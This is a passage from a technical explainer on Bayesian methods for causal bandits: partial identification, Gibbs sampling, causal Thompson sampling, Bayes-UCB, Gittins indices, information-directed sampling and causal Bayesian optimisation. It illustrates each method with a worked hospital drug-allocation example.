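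Richardson, Evans and Robins (2011), in *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes*, show the same sensitivity in a real trial of a cholesterol drug. Of 337 participants, 165 were assigned the drug, but 64 of them did not take enough to count as treated. There are eight types of participant, because people who would take the drug if assigned it and people who would not can each have any of the four response patterns. Starting from a prior count of 1 for each type, Richardson and colleagues raised the count for people who never take the drug but would benefit from it to 1.2, and lowered the count for people who never take it and would not improve either way to 0.8. The posterior for the drug's effect moved considerably, although every group in the data that could contain anyone had at least 12 people. Experts they consulted suggested a weaker prior with a count of 1/8 per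 type, which made the posterior more sensitive and gave it several peaks.

They recommend separating what the data determine from what the data leave open. In the cholesterol trial, the average effect is about 0.39 + 0.39g, where g is the unknown share of people not taking the drug who would improve if they took it. Readers can choose their own value of g, which gives an effect between 0.39 and 0.78.

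More data does help estimate the range itself more precisely. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a posterior concentrates on the correct set of possible values, even when the data cannot identify a single value. *Bayesian Inference for Confounding Variables and Limited Information* (2025) uses a prior that includes possible hidden causes and gives more weight to spread-out distributions over the hidden possibilities. Its posteriors are typically wider than those of methods that assume no hidden causes.

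An agent that can act learns more, because results from do(X=1) and do(X=0) each fix one more of the seven numbers. The remaining two determine only how each patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related, which does not affect any action's reward. The prior's influence on the estimated rewards therefore fades once the office has tried every action often enough.

### Gibbs sampling

Updating the eight shares by counting is no longer possible, because the office does not know any patient's type. A recovery under do(X=1) could even come from four types, since the office overrode the doctor's choice. Gibbs sampling gets around this by alternating between two easy steps:

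1. Given the current shares, draw a type for each patient from the types that fit the patient's record.
2. Given these types, add the number of patients of each type to its prior count, and draw new shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.

After many repetitions, the shares drawn in the second step follow the posterior distribution. The office discards the early draws, which still depend on where the process started.

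For example, suppose the current shares equal the posterior means after the hundred records, and the next patient recovers under do(X=1). The probability that the patient would have got the drug anyway and is "helped" is 14/58 = 0.24, and it is the same for "always recovers". The probability that the patient would not have got it and is "helped" is 0.19, and for "always recovers" it is 0.33. The office draws one of these four combinations, counts the patient under it and continues.

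The work can grow with the number of past patients, which does not happen when the office only stores counts. In the hospital, however, patients with identical records are interchangeable, and there are eight kinds of record, four from passive patients and two from each order. For each kind of record, the office can draw how many patients have each type, without going through the patients one by one.

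*A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance* (Chickering and Pearl, 1996) describes a program that uses Gibbs sampling to analyze trials in which some people do not take their assigned treatment. A clinician enters prior beliefs about the sizes of the subpopulations, and the program combines them with the trial data.

*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the idea to any causal graph whose recorded variables have finitely many values. It proves that each hidden variable can be replaced by one with finitely many states without changing anything the model could predict about the recorded variables, including what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. The replacement has one state for each combination of ways the variables in its group can respond to their parents. For the hospital,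 this gives 2 × 4 = 8 states, one for each type above.

They also describe a collapsed version of the sampler that assigns types without drawing the shares. It draws each patient's type with a weight equal to the type's prior count plus the number of other patients currently assigned to it. They recommend this version when there are many types and the two-step version when there are few.

In their tests, the posterior draws spanned the known limits where the data left the answer open, and narrowed to the true value where the data determined it. One case of the second kind resembles a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure. If the hospital records blood pressure and severity has no direct influence on it, the office can estimate the drug's effect on blood pressure and blood pressure's effect on recovery, then combine them, even though severity is hidden. In a simulation of a graph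 of this kind with 10,000 passive records, the posterior narrowed toward the true probability of 0.5085.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the sampler for posterior sampling, with an agent that draws models that include the hidden variables. The priors give each hidden state a count of 1 and equal probability to every way a variable could respond. An agent needs far fewer hidden states if it only has to predict the results of its policies, and not what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. For example, if recovery had five binary causes including the drug, and only the drug and recovery shared a hidden cause, there would be about 8.6 billion response types, but the paper's construction would need only 128 states.

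They prove that the Bayesian regret is at most of order √(T·log T) over T rounds. They also simulated 100 random models on each of three graphs, including one that models a doctor who can prescribe medication, behavioural therapy or both for alcohol dependence. Over 1,100 rounds, their agent had lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling with a separate belief for each policy, because it could use the results of one policy to evaluate others.

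The same alternation handles missing values. Suppose the hospital records severity for most patients, but not for one who got the drug and recovered. With the true tables, this patient is severe with probability 0.16/0.256 = 0.625. The office draws a severity with that probability, updates the tables as if the record were complete, draws new tables and repeats. This assumes that, given the rest of the record, whether severity is missing does not depend on its value.

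In *Bayesian Graphical Models, Intention-to-Treat, and the Rubin Causal Model*, Madigan applies this approach to trials with non-compliance. He warns that the results can depend on the prior and that the sampler may converge poorly when much of the data is missing. One of his examples is a trial of vitamin A supplements in Sumatra with 23,682 participants, some of whom did not receive the supplements assigned to their village. With uniform priors, the posterior for the effect on those who took the supplements when assigned them was almost flat between one fewer and seven more survivors per 1,000.

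### Keeping passive and experimental records apart

A simpler remedy is to give each action its own Beta belief about its reward, so that passive records count only towards do(). After the hundred records, with 62 recoveries, do() has Beta(63, 39), while do(X=0) and do(X=1) still have Beta(1, 1). Posterior sampling would choose do() for about 38% of patients and each of the others for about 31%. This avoids the bias, but it reduces the problem to an ordinary three-armed bandit, and the office gains little from its records.

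The sampler can get some information from the limits that passive records place on each reward. When it draws a reward for do(X=1), it can reject values outside the interval from 0.256 to 0.816 and draw again. In the hospital example this changes almost nothing, because the intervals are wide and both contain 0.68, the true reward of the best action.

Limits help when the best action's reward is above another action's upper limit. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, built such a case from the International Stroke Trial, a large randomised trial of aspirin and heparin. To imitate a hidden common cause, they filtered the data by patient characteristics under four different rules and then hid those characteristics. Comparing the resulting groups gives tighter limits than a single set of passive records would.

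| | True reward | Limits from 9,650 filtered records |
|---|---|---|
| No aspirin | 0.620 | 0.591 to 0.651 |
| Aspirin | 0.695 | 0.484 to 0.753 |

The limits overlap, so the records do not show which treatment is better. But an agent that tries aspirin will soon find that its reward is above 0.651, the most that withholding aspirin can achieve. Zhang and Bareinboim used an upper confidence bound rule and capped each action's optimistic estimate at its upper limit. The capped rule had a cumulative regret of 0.07, against 38.63 for the same rule without limits. With limits from only 300 records, the regret was 37.94, almost the same as with none. A third agent started from the recovery rates in the filtered records as if they came from experiments. Its regret was 373.42, equivalent to withholding aspirin about 5,000 times at a loss of 0.075 per patient.

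### The player's intended choice

Sometimes an agent can observe a trace of the hidden cause before it acts. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines. The machines sense whether a player is drunk and adjust their payouts to that and to whether their lights are blinking. Players don't know that these two things also drive their choice of machine. All four combinations are equally common. The table gives the probability of winning, with an asterisk where players naturally choose that machine:

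| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. A state inspector who sends players to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither result favors one machine, so an ordinary bandit method learns nothing useful.

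A player's inclination helps predict which machine is more likely to win. Among players about to choose machine 1, the average chance of winning is 15% on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2. For players about to choose machine 2, these numbers are reversed. A player who always goes against their inclination therefore wins 45% of the time, without knowing anything about drunkenness or lights.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. The agent notes which action it is about to take, then takes the action with the highest expected reward given that intention. Their version of posterior sampling, causal Thompson sampling, keeps a Beta belief for each pair of intention and final action, which makes four beliefs in the casino. It uses no causal graph or probability tables, so it does not share evidence across table rows as the office does when severity is recorded. It learns from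 passive records what happens when players follow their intentions, so it needs experiments only for the two beliefs about going against them.

The algorithm also multiplies the draw for whichever action currently looks worse by one minus the gap between the two estimates. With estimates of 0.45 and 0.15, the multiplier is 0.7. This makes the agent favour the leading action more strongly than ordinary posterior sampling would, so it no longer takes each action with the probability that it is best.

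They simulated 1,000 rounds of play in this casino and in a second one, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. In the second casino, machine 1 looks better in passive records (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 looks better in a randomised test (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to go against the inclination.

| Average cumulative regret | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling that ignores the intention | 150.47 | 83.56 |
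| Posterior sampling with the intention as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the intention at all. Causal Thompson sampling adds the passive records and the shrunken draws, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The agents also started with the exact passive win rates, which a real player would have to estimate.

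The hospital could use the same idea by asking each doctor what they intend to do before the office decides. With severity hidden, the true recovery rates are:

| Doctor's intention | Share of patients | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 0.44 | 0.582 | 0.409 |
| Withhold it | 0.56 | 0.757 | 0.643 |

The pooled office compared 0.582 with 0.643, which are recovery rates for different kinds of patients. If the office keeps a separate belief for each of the four cells, the hundred passive records give it Beta(27, 19) and Beta(37, 21) for two of them. These are the same counts that misled it before, but now they apply to the right groups. It has to learn the other two cells by overruling doctors. Here it would find that the drug is better for both groups. In the version where the drug harms mild cases, it would find that following the doctor is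 better for both.

The method requires an observable intention, so it would not work for an automated system with no inclination of its own, or for an office that decides before any doctor has seen the patient. It also assumes that doctors state the intention they would have acted on if left alone.

### Data from other environments

A hospital may also have records from elsewhere. Like the prior counts, these are useful only for the parts of the model that work the same way in both places. Bellot and colleagues extend this use of outside records to graphs with hidden common causes.

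In one example, a trial tests a blood pressure treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and the historical records come from an older population. The reward depends on age, blood pressure and a hidden factor. In the historical population, 60% of people are old, and the low dose has an expected reward of 0.6, against 0.5 for the high dose. In the trial population, 40% are old, and the low dose's expected reward falls to 0.4, while the high dose's stays at 0.5. An agent that relied on the historical result would choose the wrong dose for the trial, even if its estimates for the historical population were perfect.

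Their method starts from a causal graph in which the researcher marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two environments. The unmarked variables have the same hidden-state probabilities and responses in both environments, so the agent learns these from all the data. For the marked variables, it learns them only from data from its own environment. The agent then uses posterior sampling on the model of its own environment, approximating the posterior by simulation.

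Suppose a neighbouring hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same drug, but its doctors give the drug to 95% of patients. Neither hospital records severity. If 64.6% of the neighbour's patients got the drug and recovered, the reward of do(X=1) lies between 0.646 and 0.696 in both hospitals, because only the prescribing differs. The office knows from its own records that do() has a reward of about 0.616, so it can drop do() without an experiment. It still has to test do(X=0), since the neighbour's doctors almost never withhold the drug.

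Bellot and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order √(H·T), where H is the entropy of the best action given the outside data. In the hospital that doesn't record severity, even unlimited passive records of its own would leave H at about 1.06 with a count of 1 for each type, just below the maximum of 1.10. With severity recorded, a hundred records lowered H to 0.586.

They note that H can also understate the value of outside data, because the agent may learn a lot about each reward and still be unsure which is highest. The bound holds only if the researcher has marked every real difference. If the neighbour's patients were healthier and nobody had marked that difference, the office could take the neighbour's interval of 0.646 to 0.696 as its own and drop do() even though it was the best choice.

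## Other Bayesian rules for choosing an action

Posterior sampling has two parts, a way to represent beliefs and a rule for choosing an action from them, and an office can change either part alone. It could keep the Dirichlet counts and take the action with the highest average reward, the one with the highest plausible reward, or the one that starts the best long-term plan. It could also keep drawing models at random but represent its beliefs with something other than counts.

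A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the hospital has an old drug with a known recovery rate of 0.6 and an untried new drug. The office has a Beta(1, 1) belief about the new drug's recovery rate, so its estimate is 0.5 and the probability that the new drug is better is 0.4. If the office could learn the true rate before choosing a drug, it would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 recoveries per patient.

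### The highest posterior mean

The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest estimated reward. The office estimates a recovery rate of 0.5 for the new drug and 0.6 for the old one, so it gives the old drug. It learns nothing about the new drug from that patient, so it keeps giving the old one and loses an average of 80 recoveries per thousand patients. Russo and colleagues describe this greedy rule as two steps: estimate one model, then act as if it were true. The first step discards the uncertainty about the model.

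In a causal model, a greedy office that settles on do() still learns about the other two actions through the table rows they share, so it may discover that one of them is better. But if it always orders the drug, it never gets another record of an untreated patient. Its estimate for untreated severe cases would still rest on eight people from the hundred passive records, and it would never correct an error in that estimate.

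### An upper quantile

A more optimistic office could rank actions by how good they might plausibly be. It picks a level such as 95% and finds, for each action, the reward that it is 95% sure the action does not exceed. It then takes the action with the highest such value. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, analyses a version called Bayes-UCB, in which the level in round t is

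1 − 1/(t · (log t)^c)

with c a constant. The level rises over time, so an action that the office has neglected for long enough eventually gets another chance. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, compares this with the margin that ordinary upper confidence bound rules add to an action's average, which protects a good action that has had bad luck.

With c = 0, the level in round t is 1 − 1/t. The office starts with the old drug, because the new drug's quantile is 0 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2. In round 3 it is 0.667, so the office tries the new drug. If that patient does not recover, the belief becomes Beta(1, 2) and the office returns to the old drug until round 7. After f failures and no successes, it tries the new drug again once t exceeds 2.5^(f+1), which means rounds 3, 7, 16, 40 and 98. (Kaufmann's version also starts by trying every action once.)

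In the long run, no method can do much better than trying inferior actions less and less often. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in an ordinary bandit problem, a method that does well whatever the true rewards are must choose each inferior action at least about log(T)/d times in T rounds, where d is the relative entropy between the reward distributions of the inferior action and the best one. For recovery rates of 0.54 and 0.68, d is 0.042, so the number of inferior choices must grow by about 54 each time the number of patients grows tenfold.

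Kaufmann proves that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB achieves this limit for any prior that gives every possible reward a positive density. In 2016, the matching proofs for posterior sampling covered only specific priors. In her simulations, the two methods performed about equally well on individual problems. When she averaged over problems drawn from a flat prior, with 5 to 20 actions and up to 20,000 rounds, posterior sampling's regret grew at about the lowest possible rate, and Bayes-UCB's grew faster. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) proves logarithmic bounds on the Bayesian regret of the quantile approach. The proof relies on the agent always taking the action with the highest upper bound, so extending it to posterior sampling would take more work.

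For a causal model with Dirichlet rows, an action's reward is a sum of products and has no standard distribution, so the office can estimate its quantile by drawing a thousand models and computing the reward in each. After the hundred passive records, the 99% quantile is about 0.82 for do(X=1), 0.71 for do(X=0) and 0.72 for do(). The office would therefore order the drug for every patient until the results lowered that action's quantile to the level of the others. Posterior sampling would start trying all three actions immediately.

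The rule also treats each action's uncertainty separately. If the office is unsure how many patients are severe cases, the quantiles for do(X=0) and do(X=1) both rise, even though a change in that number would often move both rewards in the same direction. Posterior sampling avoids this by comparing the actions within one sampled model.

### Planning over future beliefs

Bayes-adaptive planning finds the plan with the highest expected number of recoveries, given a prior and a fixed number of patients. The office treats its beliefs as a state that changes with each result, and works backwards from the last patient.

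In the example, the state is the pair of counts for the new drug and the number of patients left. If the new drug's estimated rate is m, giving it to the next patient is worth

m + m × (value after a recovery) + (1 − m) × (value after a failure)

where both values assume that the office chooses as well as possible afterwards. With one patient left, the new drug is worth 0.5 and the old one 0.6. With three left, the calculation goes as follows:

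- After a recovery, the estimate rises to 2/3. Continuing with the new drug for the last two patients is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367, which is more than 1.2 for the old drug.
- After a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the office returns to the old drug for 1.2.
- Trying the new drug is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, and the old drug is worth 1.8.

With three patients left, the office keeps to the old drug. With four left, the value after a recovery is 2.067 and the value after a failure is 1.8, so trying the new drug is worth 2.433, compared with 2.4 for the old one. The extra patient makes the experiment worthwhile because one more person can benefit if the new drug turns out to be good.

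The same calculation gives each action a finite-horizon Gittins index. Suppose the office could give the new drug at most r times, had to pay a fixed price for each use, and could stop at any time. The index is the highest price at which the office would still start using the drug. For a drug with a flat prior, the index is 0.5, 0.556, 0.591 and 0.616 for r = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it first exceeds the old drug's 0.6 at r = 4.

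John Gittins proved in 1979 that indices of this kind solve a related problem exactly. If the actions' rewards are independent, the agent goes on forever, and each round counts for a constant fraction of the one before, then the best plan is to always take the action with the highest index. When each round counts 0.9 times as much as the last, an untried action with a flat prior has an index of 0.70. At 0.99 the index is 0.87, because the later rounds, in which the agent can use what it learns, count for more.

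With a fixed number of equally important rounds, taking the action with the highest index is not always optimal. However, when Kaufmann simulated a million two-action problems for up to 70 rounds, the index rule's average regret was very close to that of the best plan. Computing the indices takes much less work than full planning, since each one involves the beliefs about a single action, but she could still run the rule only up to 1,000 rounds for binary rewards. In one of her tests, with success rates of 0.05 and 0.15, the index rule clearly beat both Bayes-UCB and posterior sampling.

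This shortcut doesn't work for causal models, because an index describes one action on its own and assumes that beliefs about the others stay the same while the agent tries it. In the hospital, one severe patient on do(X=1) changes the estimates for all three actions. The office would therefore have to plan over its whole set of counts, which could be in 1.6 million states after ten patients and about 6 × 10¹⁵ after a hundred.

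Besides the computation, Ortega and Braun object that full planning makes the office settle the entire plan before the first patient arrives, which commits a lot of resources to a model and a prior that no evidence has yet supported. For example, a four-patient plan that gives the new drug only one chance is optimal under a Beta(1, 1) prior, but it may be a poor plan if that prior was chosen carelessly.

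### Information-directed sampling

An office can also weigh the cost of each action against what it expects to learn from it, without planning several rounds ahead. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose choosing the probabilities of the actions so as to minimise

(expected regret this round)² / (expected information about which action is best)

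This is the information ratio from the regret proof for posterior sampling. That proof shows only that posterior sampling keeps the ratio below a limit, whereas information-directed sampling minimizes it in every round.

In the example, the old drug has an expected regret of 0.68 − 0.6 = 0.08 and gives no information. The new drug has a regret of 0.18. Its information gain is 0.126, because a patient recovers with probability 0.8 if the new drug is the better one and 0.3 if it is not. If the office gives the new drug with probability q, the ratio is

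(0.08 + 0.10q)² / (0.126q)

This ratio is smallest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.253. Posterior sampling uses q = 0.4, which gives a ratio of 0.285, and the greedy rule's ratio is infinite. After one recovery, information-directed sampling always gives the new drug, while posterior sampling gives it 64% of the time. After one failure, information-directed sampling gives it 8% of the time and posterior sampling 16%. Information-directed sampling therefore explores more at first, and its next choice depends more on the result.

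The optimal probabilities never need to involve more than two actions, which simplifies the computation, but some randomness is necessary. Russo and Van Roy consider a known action and an uncertain one, as here, and a rule that always chooses the same action for a given posterior. If the rule ever chooses the known action, the posterior stays the same, so the rule chooses that action forever. If it chooses the uncertain action whatever the posterior, it continues to do so even when the evidence suggests that the known action is better.

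The largest gains come from actions that are never the best choice but reveal which one is. In another of their examples, one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0. An eleventh action always gives 0.5 or less, and the exact amount identifies the best action. Posterior sampling never takes the eleventh action, because it is certainly not the best, and loses 4.5 in reward on average while it tries the others one by one. Information-directed sampling takes the eleventh action once, loses 0.85 on average, and then always takes the best action.

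The knowledge gradient rule is a weaker alternative that looks only one round ahead. It values an action by how much one more result would improve the office's next decision. If the old drug had a recovery rate of 0.7, a single recovery would raise the new drug's estimate only to 0.667. No single result could change the office's decision, so the rule would never try the new drug, even with a million patients to come and a 30% chance that the new drug is better. Information-directed sampling values evidence that is useful only in combination with later results.

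Elahi and colleagues adapted the rule to causal models with Dirichlet rows. In each round, their agent draws 1,000 complete models from its posterior, computes every action's reward in each model and records the best action. It averages over the draws to estimate each action's expected regret and information gain, then checks every pair of actions for the mixture with the lowest ratio. In the hospital example, this takes 14,000 gamma draws per patient, compared with 14 for posterior sampling.

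Their version beat posterior sampling in the simulations, but its regret bound is no better, even with exact values for regret and information.

With 1,000 draws, the bound guarantees nothing. It has to include a margin for error in the estimated information gain, and at a 99% confidence level that margin is 1.39 with three actions and 3.82 with nine. A binary reward can provide at most log 2 = 0.69 of information, so the proof can't exclude a true gain of zero, which would make the bound infinite. By the same formula, a million draws with three actions would still leave a margin of about 0.08, which is large next to the gain of 0.126 in the drug example. The agent in the experiments ignored these margins and used the plain averages.

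The method's measure of information covers only the reward. The agent uses severity and treatment to update its beliefs after each round, but not to judge how informative an action will be. Russo and Van Roy's original definition counts everything the agent observes.

The difference can change the choice. Take the version of the hospital where the drug harms mild cases, so that every treated patient recovers with probability 0.5. Suppose the office knows all four recovery rates, thinks the share of severe cases is equally likely to be 40% or 70%, and can only order the drug or withhold it. Withholding the drug gives a recovery rate of 0.54 if 40% of cases are severe and 0.42 if 70% are. The expected regret is 0.02 for ordering the drug and 0.04 for withholding it.

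Under either action, the patient's severity provides 0.046 of information about which action is best, so an office that counted this information would order the drug, which has the lower regret. The chance of recovery under the drug is 50% whatever the share of severe cases, so the reward from ordering it provides no information, while the reward from withholding it provides 0.007. An office that counted only the information from the reward would therefore withhold the drug every time and lose twice as much per round, even though it could learn the same thing from the patients' notes.

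Elahi and colleagues also exclude every action that the graph shows can never be the best. This would remove an action like the eleventh one above, which gives information-directed sampling its greatest advantage.

### How many patients are left

The rules differ most when there are few rounds. For four patients and the two drugs, they give these results:

| Rule | Chance that the first patient gets the new drug | Expected recoveries among the four |
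|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 1 | 2.433 |
| Highest posterior mean | 0 | 2.400 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.8 | 2.380 |
| Upper quantile, level 1 − 1/t | 0 | 2.333 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.4 | 2.325 |

Posterior sampling comes last. It ignores the number of remaining patients, so it still gives the new drug with probability 0.4 when only one patient is left and no later patient will benefit from the result. Information-directed sampling has the same fault and would give the new drug with probability 0.8 in that case. The quantile rule's level depends on how many rounds have passed, not on how many remain.

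Full planning is therefore the best rule for a short, known horizon when the problem is small enough to compute. When the problem is too large, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean is a reasonable fallback for the last few rounds, and in this example it is optimal for the last three. It is always optimal for a single final decision, because the results have no further use. After the hundred passive records, the office expects a recovery probability of 0.671 for one last patient if it orders the drug, compared with about 0.656 if it draws a model from the posterior and takes the best action under that model.

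Over a long run the order reverses, because the greedy office keeps losing 0.08 recoveries per patient while the other rules' losses per patient shrink towards zero. Posterior sampling is the easiest of these other rules to run on a causal model, since it needs one draw per round. Information-directed sampling is worth its extra computation when some actions are much more informative than others, or when avoiding a mistake matters much more than saving a second of computer time.

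An office that does not know how long its programme will continue can discount future patients. If the programme has a 1% chance of ending after each patient, each future patient counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Gittins solved this discounted problem. The new drug's index of 0.87 would justify trying it even if the old drug had a recovery rate of 0.8.

### Beliefs without probability tables

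These rules need only a distribution over the actions' rewards, which need not come from Dirichlet counts. The simplest alternative is a separate Beta distribution for each action, which Elahi and colleagues used as a baseline. That baseline and their causal posterior sampling both take the action that is best in a random draw from the posterior, so comparing them shows the benefit of representing beliefs with a causal model. Comparing causal posterior sampling with information-directed sampling shows the benefit of the rule for choosing an action.

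If the office keeps a separate belief about each action, evidence about one action doesn't inform its beliefs about the others, but errors in a causal graph can't affect these beliefs. Not sharing evidence loses little with three actions. Separate beliefs become impractical when the office can choose a dose, because each of the infinitely many doses would need its own belief.

Causal Bayesian optimisation, which Aglietti and colleagues introduced in 2020, represents the effect of a dose as a smooth, unknown curve. The agent's belief about the curve is a Gaussian process, in which outcomes at nearby doses are strongly correlated, so a trial at 10 mg is also evidence about 12 mg. Before any experiment, the agent uses the causal graph to estimate each dose's effect from passive records. The belief is centred on this estimate and is wider at doses that are rare in the records, where the estimate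 is less certain. The agent then uses a scoring rule to pick the next dose. The method suits problems with few, expensive experiments. One example in the literature is a doctor who prescribes drugs to lower a patient's level of prostate-specific antigen, a marker for prostate cancer.

Most versions of causal Bayesian optimization require the full causal graph. Durand, Annadani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Causal Graphs*, drop this requirement by keeping a probability for each possible set of direct causes of the outcome. Every experiment updates both these probabilities and the belief about the curve. The posterior has an exact formula when the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Otherwise, a Gaussian process approximates it. On simulated graphs, the method found outcomes as good as those from methods given the full graph, and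 it scaled to at least 100 variables. An earlier method that learned the full graph did not scale to large graphs.

The shortcut depends on three assumptions: the outcome influences none of the other variables, the agent can set all of the outcome's direct causes, and no hidden common cause affects the outcome. The second assumption fails in the hospital because nobody can set severity. Durand and colleagues found in simulations that the shortcut can still work in such cases if the agent still identifies the causes it cannot set. If severity went unrecorded, the third assumption would fail as well.

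Linear causal models are another option for variables that take many values. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and the agent is uncertain about the weights. For a reward with ten binary causes, a probability table has 1,024 rows, while a linear model has only ten weights and a constant. *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) studies a known graph of N variables in which the agent can switch each variable between two mechanisms, giving 2^N possible interventions. For example, an advertiser might replace its click-prediction algorithm with one that responds to the same inputs, so the arrows into it stay. At most 2Nd weights determine the rewards of all the interventions, where d is the largest number of parents any variable has, so the agent doesn't estimate each reward separately.

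Their posterior sampling method has Bayesian regret of order d^(L+1/2) · √(N·T), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of arrows on the longest path. With 20 variables, two parents each and paths of length two, the factor in front of √T is about 25, compared with 1,024 for a method that treats every intervention as a separate arm. With paths of length ten it is about 6,500, so the bound is worse than the one for separate arms. The bound grows with L because small errors in the weights multiply along a path. A lower bound in the same paper also grows exponentially with L, so some of this growth is unavoidable.

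A linear model has few unknowns, but without extra terms it gives the drug the same effect on everyone. In the version of the hospital example where the drug lowers the recovery rate of mild cases by 0.2 and raises that of severe cases by 0.2, a randomised trial would give a single effect of −0.04. An office that relied on this figure would withhold the drug from everyone, even if it could see each patient's severity before choosing. Probability tables can represent the two effects separately because each combination of severity and treatment has its own row.

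### Experiments for learning the model

Sometimes the office wants to know how the system works and does not mind if the experiments lead to fewer recoveries. It might be working with laboratory samples, or it might need a model it can also use to answer questions about treatments it does not yet have. The best experiment is then the one it expects to be most informative about the model, regardless of reward.

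Herlau developed a method for choosing interventions in causal probability trees with Dirichlet priors. It assigns a probability to each candidate causal order. For every possible intervention, it predicts the outcomes, computes how much each would shift the evidence towards the true order, and averages over outcomes and orders. The agent performs the intervention with the highest expected shift, updates its beliefs and repeats.

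For two variables, the calculation compares two predictions. Suppose again that the office has the hundred passive records but does not know whether severity influences treatment or the reverse. The first graph predicts 60% mild patients under either intervention, while the second predicts 28% under do(X=1) and 84% under do(X=0). For each outcome, Herlau's score multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the logarithm of their ratio, then sums the results. The score is 0.41 for do(X=1) and 0.32 for do(X=0), so the next experiment should be to give a patient the drug.

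Herlau tested the method on 108 small data sets of real causes and effects, with prior counts chosen so that passive records alone left both directions equally likely. After 50 passive records, the method needed an average of 19 interventions to become 95% sure of the correct direction, compared with 31 for interventions picked at random. After 200 passive records, it needed 15, compared with 26 for random choice. An older method, which selects experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty about each arrow, was only slightly better than random choice. Herlau suspects that the older method would improve if its selections were partly random. Herlau's method also handled problems that no single causal graph can represent, where the value of one variable determines which of two others causes the other, and needed about half as many interventions as random choice on them.

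Using such a method to earn reward can waste effort on learning facts that do not affect the decision. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can display any number of products to a customer, who always picks their favourite of those on display. The shop does best by displaying everything, but this reveals only the customer's overall favourite. A shop that also valued learning all the customer's preferences would hide the favourite to learn the second choice, then hide both to learn the third.

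The same distinction applies to passive observation, written do(). Elahi and colleagues point out that an agent that only needs to find the best action may learn more by ordering a treatment that is rare in the records than by observing, even though observation lets every variable take its natural value. A hospital that also wants to learn its doctors' habits has to let them choose the treatment for some patients.
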